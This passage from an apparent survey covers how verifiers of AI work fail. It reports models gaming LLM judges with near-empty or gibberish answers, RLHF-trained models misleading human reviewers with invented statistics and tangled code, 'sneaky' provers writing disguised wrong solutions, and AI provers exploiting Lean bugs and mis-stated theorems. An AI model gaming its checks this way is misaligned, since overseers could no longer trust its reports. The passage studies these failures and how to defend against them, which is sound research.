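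The judges tested were a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a copy of it fine-tuned for checking answers, and xVerify, which other researchers had trained. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. The next two columns show how often the judge accepted wrong answers that were meant to fool it.

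| Judge | Precision | Recall | Fooled by near-empty answers such as "{" | Fooled by misleading openings | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 21.7% | No |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 35.0% | Yes |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% | No |

The fine-tuned copy was more accurate than the original judge on both measures on fixed data, but it was worse for training. A Qwen model trained with the original judge averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.6 when trained with the fine-tuned copy and 55.0 with the rule-based grader alone. After about 450 training steps with the fine-tuned copy, the reward rose sharply while the true score fell steeply, because the model had learned to submit either a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish.

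The true score in this experiment came from GPT-4o. Its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers, but it also accepts some empty answers, so it may have understated the problem.

Fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the difference. Huang and colleagues also added the original question to the fine-tuned judges' instructions, a change that made judges easier to fool in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The original judge still accepted more than a fifth of both kinds of deceptive answer in the table, but Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find those loopholes. Their tests with deceptive answers also did not fully predict what training would find. The fine-tuned copy accepted gibberish less often than the original did (10.6% against 20.8%), yet gibberish became one of its two main weaknesses.

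xVerify was both more accurate and harder to fool, and during training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the true score. Accuracy and resistance to attack can therefore go together, but one does not guarantee the other. Another judge, general-verifier, had the same precision as xVerify and even higher recall, but misleading openings fooled it 22.1% of the time.

Huang and colleagues say xVerify is resistant partly because it gives its verdict straight away. The other judges write out their reasoning first, and a deceptive answer can steer that reasoning. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the general-purpose judges that Zhao and colleagues tested also answered only yes or no, and some accepted most of the empty answers. Training specifically to separate right answers from wrong ones probably matters more. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 160,000 right-or-wrong verdicts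 accepted 1.1% of the empty answers, compared with 12.6% without this training.

A judge's low accuracy is still a useful warning. According to Gupta and Joshi, Yan and colleagues found that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But the judge in the collapsed "Thought Process:" run had scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, the test that Yan and colleagues built.

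### Fewer errors caught as the generator improves

A judge can also become less reliable when nobody is optimizing against it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tests judges that see no reference answer on answers from 15 language models of different strengths. Gupta and Joshi, citing this paper, report that the share of wrong answers a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers grew stronger. The general pattern held when the researchers gave the judge different instructions.

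None of these generators had been trained against the judge, and nobody had selected their answers for passing. Even so, a stronger model's errors are harder to detect than a weaker model's, presumably because the stronger model gets the easy questions right and its remaining mistakes are subtler and look more like correct work. Stroebl and colleagues found the opposite for programming tests, perhaps because tests run the program, so how convincing it looks doesn't affect the result.

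A pass can still be more trustworthy when it comes from the stronger generator. Suppose a weak generator is right 40% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the judge accepts every right answer. With the two catch rates above, about 32% of the weak generator's passing answers are wrong, compared with about 8% of the strong one's. The judge contributes little to the second figure, because only 10% of the strong generator's answers were wrong before the check.

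The two problems call for different measurements. When a generator is stronger, developers can measure the judge again on a sample of that generator's answers, and the new rate will hold until the generator changes. Under optimization, the generator changes in response to the judge's errors, so a rate measured at the start of training can soon be out of date. Both problems can occur in the same training run, since a model usually becomes more capable as it learns what the judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi note that the decline with stronger generators was observed in judges without a reference answer and remains a hypothesis for judges with one.

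### Faulty judges and faulty rubrics

For open-ended work, developers often give the judge a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria. A rubric for medical advice might require an answer to state the dose, name the main side effects and say when to see a doctor. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the total credit for those criteria.

A wrong answer can get a high score because the judge or the rubric is faulty. The judge might give credit for naming the side effects when the answer says only that "side effects are possible". Or the rubric might not mention dangerous drug combinations, in which case even a perfect judge would give full marks to an answer that meets all three criteria but recommends such a combination.

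Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two faults separately by comparing a weak judge with a panel of leading models applying the same rubrics. On medical questions, the weak judge gave credit for 10.3% of unmet criteria and withheld it for 6.8% of met ones. On science questions, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%.

They then trained a model against a weak medical judge. Among the criteria for which the model newly received credit, the share with undeserved credit grew from 39% to 65% during training. This trend did not appear with a strong judge, so a better judge largely fixed the problem of undeserved credit. But when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model was meeting more of the criteria, but its answers apparently became worse in ways the rubric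 did not cover. These judges were also language models, so the 78.4% does not measure true quality.

Better rubrics can help with the second fault. Gunjal and colleagues, also cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that models scored 32.0 on a medical test when trained with rubrics written without a reference answer, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one. Missing criteria are usually less harmful than wrong ones. In another experiment in the survey, incomplete rubrics lowered scores gradually, while negating the criteria cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9.

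Whether a model finds a judge's weakness depends partly on how closely the weakness is tied to the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models in training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer to find the biases less connected with the task. An auditing program that had no information about the biases flagged all six affected runs.

Using a more capable judge can also lead models to write answers that fool the scorer meant to detect the problem. Liu and colleagues found that models exploited judges of every size that did not reason before ruling. With reasoning judges, models instead learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used as the ground truth. One such model won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing test graded by a language model. A rising score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence of real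 improvement if the same tricks fool both judges.

Larger panels of judges have a similar weakness. Kohli estimates that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

### Hardening a judge

The usual way to make a judge harder to fool is to train it on answers that fool it, labelled as wrong. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments incorrect. A typical fragment was a statement that the problem required finding an average. They added the fragments to the existing 160,000 verdicts and trained a new 7-billion-parameter judge on the combined set.

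The new judge accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% of the time in any one case. None of the ten had appeared in its training data. Its accuracy on ordinary answers, 94.5%, did not drop noticeably. Most of the improvement over a general-purpose model came from the original 160,000 verdicts, since training on those alone had already lowered the average to 1.1%. Adding the fragments mainly improved the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%. The researchers tested the new judge only on fixed inputs and did not train another model against it.

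Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, retrained the judge to reject them, and then used it to train a model. The average number of wrong answers the judge accepted per run fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few runs with very many wrong answers accepted had raised the original average. Retraining the judge also prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred across two sets of problems.

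The hardened judges still had exploitable errors. When the researchers repeated the search against them, the new strings produced wrong passes in 8.75% to 31% of cases. The model in training had not found these strings, but the training paired only one model with one judge, and a more capable model might find them.

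## Work approved by human reviewers

When developers doubt an automatic check, they usually ask people to judge the work, as METR did when it had maintainers review AI-written patches. A person would notice at once that an answer consisting only of "Thought Process:" is empty. But Bowkis and colleagues argued that training on human approval may favour the mistakes that reviewers overlook.

### Reviewers' errors before and after training

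Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they describe as the first systematic study of the problem. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a model on people's approval.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers saw the passage, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need well over ten minutes to read the passage. The true answers came from people who had no time limit. In the programming task, reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Whether it was actually correct was determined by a test suite, which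 contained 34 tests on average.

The reading reviewers were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programming reviewers were 10 students who knew Python. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Each group judged the model's work on 250 problems, from both before and after training, without knowing which version had produced it.

Having people judge every training attempt would have cost too much, so the researchers trained the models using proxies for human approval. For the reading task, they used two reward models in separate runs. The *specific* one was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the *general* one on chatbot users' preferences. For programming, reviewers in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests in the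 suite. This proxy's correlation with the reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between reviewers.

| Task | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
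| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points respectively, while true accuracy barely changed. Anyone relying on the reviewers would have concluded that the training worked. The last two columns include only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase there does not come from a change in which problems the model failed.

Reviewers in the reading task were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model was trained, while random guessing would be wrong half the time. After the model was trained with the specific reward model, they were wrong more often than random guessing would be. Lack of effort does not explain this. Reading reviewers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

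Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent and cited invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. Wrong programs had typically failed a reviewer's first test. After training, some passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests, even where they did worse on the full suite. Their code was also more tangled, so reviewers had to rely on their tests instead of reading it.

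When the researchers trained models on the true standard instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. The effect therefore came from rewarding a stand-in for approval, not from reinforcement learning in general. Developers could easily miss it because they often look for reward hacking by reading a few outputs.

### A flaw in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model seldom had enough text to answer correctly. During training, the program cut each story to roughly a tenth of the average story length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible.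 In a rerun of the original experiment, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it probably does not explain all of the original result.

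The programming experiment had a milder form of the problem. About a third of the task descriptions were incomplete, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that reviewers found hard to read. Wen told the critics that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full story. The critics reply that those judges had other information, and that the paper doesn't mention the limitation.

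The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training produces this effect. It weakens the measurements of human error less, because the reviewers had the passage and still approved more wrong answers. The reading results show what can happen when a model can earn approval only by being persuasive. Models in the arithmetic experiments likewise ignored a loophole that worked half the time, because correct sums passed more often. Even if the code has no bugs, a model working on a problem beyond its ability can earn approval only by being persuasive, just like a model given a truncated story.

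Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. In their corrected run, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and it is unknown whether people would have found those answers more convincing than the ones from before training.

### Training against a deceptive prover

Work can also become harder to review when the model isn't rewarded for persuasion. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from before training.

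The researchers then tried to keep the solutions readable by training two models against each other. A *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* scores them. The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles at random. In the *helpful* role, it should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the *sneaky* role, it should write incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly. An answer key determines which solutions are correct. Each round has three steps:

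1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. For a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, training raises log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)), where V is the verifier's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
2. The prover trains against this verifier, which no longer changes. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of its batch. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1. Otherwise the reward is V′ if the solution fits the assigned role and −V′ if it does not.
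3. The new prover's solutions replace some of those in the verifier's training set, and both models start again from their original state.

In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The researchers also trained separate attackers. When the verifier's initial training used a hundredth of the computing power of the prover's, no attacker after the first round fooled it within 8,000 training steps. When it used a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until about the fifth round. These results give some assurance against attackers with a similar amount of training, but a longer or different search could still find a way to fool the verifier.

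The effect carried over to people. In the main human test, 75 paid checkers gave nearly 16,000 verdicts and had 45 seconds for each. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the training rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and many more were correct. The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

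In a pilot with ten people, checkers became less accurate over the rounds on the sneaky prover's solutions. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over a month. Tiredness could explain the decline, although practice should have made participants more accurate.

The training therefore seems to produce clearer correct solutions in the helpful role and better-disguised wrong ones in the other. People became better at checking only the solutions from the helpful role, where training used an answer key to penalize wrong solutions. This does not show how well people would check a prover that might be in either role.

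### Why more honest examples would not do the same

Every verifier trained on the same number of solutions per problem, and only the mixture of solutions changed between rounds, so the later verifiers' greater resistance cannot come from more data.

Honest wrong solutions may contain several visible mistakes, so a verifier can do well on them by penalizing messy work. The sneaky prover searches for wrong solutions that this verifier scores highly, which makes messiness useless as a clue. In one late example, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution is orderly throughout, so to reject it the verifier has to notice that it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Because of that error, the solution has them buying four gallons instead of three and paying $100 each instead of $75.

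Collecting such cases from honest examples would be slow. If one honest mistake in a thousand falls in a particular blind spot, finding 100 examples takes about 100,000 honest mistakes. A prover that has found the blind spot can write 100 straight away.

Deceptive examples can still train the verifier to look for the wrong thing. Under a different reward, the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed distinct styles, and the verifier did not become consistently harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise the style instead of the error. The verifier's size also mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

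### Fraud and error in financial auditing

Auditors face a version of this problem when they check a company's accounts for misstatements, which can be mistakes or deliberate. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), treats deliberate misstatements as harder to detect than mistakes. It takes effect for accounting periods starting on or after 15 December 2026.

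Fraud is harder to detect than error mainly because people conceal it. If a clerk mistakenly enters a £1,000 invoice as £10,000, an auditor who compares the ledger with the invoice will find the mistake. But someone who invents a £10,000 purchase can forge a matching invoice, and the same comparison won't reveal the fraud. People may also leave transactions out of the records or lie to the auditor. If several of them collude, false evidence can look persuasive because different people seem to confirm it. Fraud by managers is even harder to detect, because they can often alter the records or override the controls that would catch an employee.

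The IAASB therefore requires procedures aimed specifically at fraud:

- The audit team discusses how someone could commit and conceal fraud at the company.
- Auditors presume that there is a risk of fraud in how the company records revenue. They also treat managers' ability to override controls as a fraud risk at every company, however honest the managers seem.
- They make the type, timing and extent of some tests unpredictable.
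- They test entries in the ledger, including those made at the end of the reporting period, and ask whether unusual large transactions have a business purpose.
- They compare managers' past estimates with what later happened.

Making tests unpredictable helps when someone could otherwise prepare for them. It would add little if all misstatements were honest, because nobody arranges an honest mistake to avoid a test. Comparing old estimates with outcomes helps for a different reason, because a manager can choose an estimate but often cannot control the outcome.

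The standard contains no detection rates, so it cannot show how well these procedures work. Its goal is "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. It also distinguishes fraud from error by intent, which is hard to establish in a trained model. Auditors have similar trouble telling whether fraud or error caused a misstatement in an estimate, as the IAASB acknowledges. Reviewers of AI work would probably do better to use the fraud procedures whenever training has rewarded approval than to wait for evidence of intent.

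### Help from critics and debate

The main reply to these worries is that reviewers can get help. A *critic* is a model that points out possible faults for a reviewer to confirm. In a *debate*, two systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Both methods assume that recognising a fault is easier than producing good work. A reviewer with three minutes cannot study a whole passage but can look up one disputed sentence.

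Kirchner and colleagues cite McAleese and colleagues (2024), who found that critics helped to catch bugs in code written by language models. Critics are also language models, so they can miss errors or report ones that do not exist. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of aids for reviewers had not tested the aids on subtle, misleading errors. The benefits found in those studies may therefore shrink when the work has been optimized for approval.

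Kirchner and colleagues review mixed evidence on debate. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that human judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debaters optimized only for persuasiveness helped non-expert judges, both human and AI. This result suggests that optimizing for approval does less harm when an opponent can challenge each claim.

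Most of these studies used the same collection of stories as the reading task. The debaters had information that the judge lacked, and their arguments were largely verified quotations. Debate worked there by bringing out relevant facts. It may work less well when the judge has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning.

People can judge arguments poorly when nobody verifies the claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change participants' views on policy. Participants' impression that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The AI systems also made far more claims than people, and they lost their advantage over coached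 debaters when the researchers limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds.

These participants were not reviewers. Nobody had asked them to check the claims or paid them for being right, and no opponent replied. But a judge who relies on an overall impression of a debate is in a similar position, so limiting length and independently confirming quotations seem like sensible precautions.

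### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate depends on the honest side being able to show where the other side is wrong. Critics object that this may be impossible in a long argument. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and every step looks equally plausible. The dishonest system can build such an argument without identifying the wrong step, by combining plausible steps until they lead to its chosen conclusion. The honest system may have good reason to reject the conclusion and still be unable to find the mistake. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

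If the judge has time to examine only one step, the honest side has a 1% chance of challenging the flawed one. Otherwise it challenges a correct step, and its objection looks unfounded. A critic model has the same difficulty finding the flaw, and if it reports none, the reviewer may take that as a reason to approve.

Some true conclusions need long arguments, so a judge who distrusts all long arguments would distrust some sound ones. A sound argument of 100 steps may look just like the flawed one. Even if each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 are right is about 37% (0.99^100). A judge who can assess each step reliably would find the flaw by examining every step, but that would take the time that debate is meant to save.

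It is unclear how often real arguments take this form. The sneaky solutions in the school mathematics experiments do not appear to have done so. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 assess small portions of each wrong solution, the average portion scored better in later rounds, but the worst portion still scored very low. However, those solutions were only a few steps long, so there were few places where a flaw could go unnoticed.

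## Mathematical proofs checked by machine

An obfuscated argument of 100 steps can get past a judge who has time to examine only one of them. A computer can examine all 100 if each step is written in a form it can check. Some mathematicians write their proofs this way, and AI systems now do too. A proof checker's rating is meant to hold no matter who supplies the proof, including someone trying to get an invalid proof accepted.

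### Error rates and guarantees

A check is *complete* if it accepts every true claim that comes with a proper proof. It is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, no matter who presents it or how. Some checks involve chance, so computer scientists usually define soundness as accepting with probability at most ε, for every false claim and every claimant.

A measured error rate is an average. Suppose a wrong decision d makes up a share q(d) of the wrong decisions in a sample, and the check accepts it with probability a(d). The measured wrong-pass rate is

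w = Σ q(d) · a(d).

Soundness requires a(d) ≤ ε for every possible d, including those absent from the sample. Training and search shift q towards the decisions with the highest a(d). This can raise w from almost 0 to 1 without any change to the check, but if the check is sound, w cannot exceed ε.

A *checksum* is a number that a program computes from a file so that the recipient can detect damage. It catches accidental damage much more reliably than deliberate forgery. A 32-bit checksum has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a randomly damaged file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching the original's checksum. But the method of calculation is public. If a payment order uses a common checksum called CRC-32, someone who alters the amount can work out four extra bytes that restore the original checksum, so the altered file always passes the check.

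A *message authentication code* also depends on a secret key that only the sender and the recipient have. In a simple version, the message is a number m smaller than p, a prime number just below 2³². The key consists of two random numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1. The sender attaches the code

t = a·m + b (mod p),

which is the remainder after dividing a·m + b by p. A forger who has seen m and t and wants to substitute another message m′ needs the code t + a(m′ − m). Every value of a is still equally likely, because each one fits what the forger saw with exactly one value of b. All p possible codes are therefore equally likely too, and a guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries, however much computing power the forger has.

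The checksum and the code have the same error rate, but the checksum's rate depends on the damage being random, and an attacker can choose the damage. The code's rate depends instead on the randomness of the key, which the attacker can't influence.

In this simple version, the sender must use each key only once, because two messages sent with the same key would reveal it. Practical codes let the sender reuse a key many times, and forging them takes either the key or an infeasible search. Trying all 2¹²⁸ values of a 128-bit key at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Their security depends on the unproved assumption that no much faster method exists.

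### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. The writer gives a statement and then either a full proof or instructions, called *tactics*, for building one. Lean expands these into small steps, and a part of Lean called the *kernel* checks each step against a short, fixed set of logical rules. For example, the rules allow someone to derive B from A and "A implies B", but not to make the common mistake of deriving A from B and "A implies B".

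Only the kernel has to be reliable, because it checks whatever the tactics or an AI system produce. A persuasive style doesn't affect the check. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover wrote a neat but wrong solution to the painting problem, which the kernel would reject at the line that gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25. If the rules are consistent and the kernel applies them correctly, ε is zero for the formal statement, so a deceptive prover gains nothing from more tries.

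Lean is incomplete in the strict sense. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind leaves some true statements about whole numbers without a proof. A more common obstacle is the work of writing out every step of a proof. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

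### A false claim with a valid proof

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a bank wants to prove that no withdrawal can take an account below zero, and a programmer writes:

```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this proof, even though nothing in the statement stops a customer from withdrawing £3 from an account that holds £2. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). None of these is negative, so Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0. The theorem proves only that a natural number is never negative.

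Subtraction works as usual if the statement uses the integers, ℤ, instead of ℕ. The statement is then false, since 2 − 3 = −1, so it has no valid proof. Requiring the withdrawal to be no larger than the balance makes the statement true, but the bank's software then has to enforce that condition.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found several cases of this subtraction error in problem sets that developers use to compare AI provers. Contradictory conditions can also make a wrong statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. One problem defined N as the shortest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. The smaller numbers included zero, which is trivially a period of every sequence, so no sequence could meet the condition.

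A system that searches for any valid proof tends to find an easy one, and a badly translated problem may have a very easy proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite Aristotle, an AI system that solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Extra axioms and software bugs

An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three, but anyone can add more, and a file that adds P as an axiom can then prove P in one step. Programmers who have not yet proved a statement often write "sorry" in place of the proof, which also lets later proofs use the statement as a fact. Both gaps are much easier to catch than a wrong statement, because Lean can list every axiom a proof relies on and a grader can reject any that are not on an approved list.

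Bugs in the software are harder to rule out. The tactic native_decide relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and bugs in the compiler's output have led to proofs of contradictions. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, another tactic could report success even though no theorem had gone through the normal kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug.

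Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, and they don't show whether training taught the model to use the bug. They do show that a system many people had considered impossible to fool passed proofs it should have rejected. The Lean community has since released *comparator*, a stricter grader that allows only a conservative set of axioms and excludes unsafe tactics. Rechecking a proof with a second, independently written kernel also helps, unless both kernels have the same bug.

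### What the audit of formal benchmarks found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five widely used benchmarks for faulty statements, using programs that look for known hazards. Counting modified copies and subsets, they searched 13 versions.

| Benchmark | Versions | Problems in all versions | Findings | Mechanically proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
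| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings. The most common is a division with no condition to exclude a zero divisor, which is a hazard because Lean defines 2 ÷ 0 as 0, though it may be harmless in a particular problem. A program confirmed the fault in 398 cases, for example by finding numbers that refute the statement. Half of these were unsound axioms in ProverBench.

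Neither total gives an error rate for the benchmarks, because the same problem can appear in several versions and one problem can trigger several warnings. The programs also cannot detect statements that have no internal defects but differ from the original problem.

Faults in problem statements can lower a prover's score as well as raise it. Two AI provers solved none of 20 problems with proven faults that made them unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. But repairing ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the scores.

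### Translating problems into Lean automatically

AI systems increasingly do the translation themselves, which researchers call *autoformalization*. Gupta and Joshi cite one system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and accepts those it can prove. Its precision was 84.5%, so roughly one accepted answer in six was wrong. Rule-based graders are more precise on mathematics, but they need an answer key and this system does not. The 84.5% figure applies only to this system.

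Language models can help find bad translations, but human experts still have to make the final decision. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems whose faults they already knew. It found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right. It also helps to prove or disprove simple instances of a theorem to see whether its definitions behave as they should, as the audit instructions in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) suggest. In the bank example, trying a balance of 2 and a withdrawal of 3 would expose the mistake.

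A system that writes both the formal statement and the proof needs extra care. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and proves it, while a separate program checks every step of the proof. That program cannot check whether the translation matches the problem. If developers also rewarded the system for each accepted proof, they would encourage translations that are easy to prove. It is safer for someone else to write and check the formal statement before the system starts searching for a proof.

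### OpenAI's Lean proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results had been formalized. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave 42% in late November. It also reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs without Lean verification.

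If OpenAI used a fallible check to select those proofs from about 4,000 problems, the selection makes errors among them more likely. The number of failed attempts makes no difference if the check is sound and the formal statement matches the intended problem.

In September, OpenAI had already published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI claims the proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, which would settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the AI agents took about 88 hours to find the result and another 17 to write and check it in Lean.

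But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof differs from the written one. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Another bound differs in both its statement and its proof. The Lean proof therefore does not guarantee that the written argument is right. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

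They use a simpler example to explain how such a mismatch arises. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a wrong proof of this claim, which factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

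This result arises because the system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by proving the theorem another way. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their proof covers the worst cases, so it doesn't rule out reliable translation of ordinary papers.

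A valid proof may also fail to give mathematicians what they want from it. The mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Lean checks whether a theorem follows from its axioms, but not whether the proof explains anything.

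### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people who hope to supervise highly capable AI systems argue that checking work is easier than doing it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it.

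Applying this to supervision also requires assuming that the work people want to delegate resembles problems in NP, and that checking remains easy when a capable system chooses what to submit.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that problems in NP are by definition the ones with easy checks, so they provide little evidence about other work. His counterexample is that writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops. Checking is harder because the checker must handle any program someone might submit, while the writer needs to produce only one. Wentworth thinks security is similar, because writing secure software is easier than confirming that someone else's is secure.

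A checker can reject anything that is not clearly right and ask for another attempt. For example, to make sure programs stop, it could accept only those without recursion in which every loop repeats a number of times fixed in advance. This check is sound, because it never accepts a program that runs forever, but incomplete, because it rejects many programs that do stop. The writer has to make the program easy to check. Wentworth doubts that asking again works when an adversary is looking for submissions that fool the checker. This doubt applies to a human reviewer's sense of what is clearly right, but not to the rule about loops and recursion, because no program that follows it runs forever.

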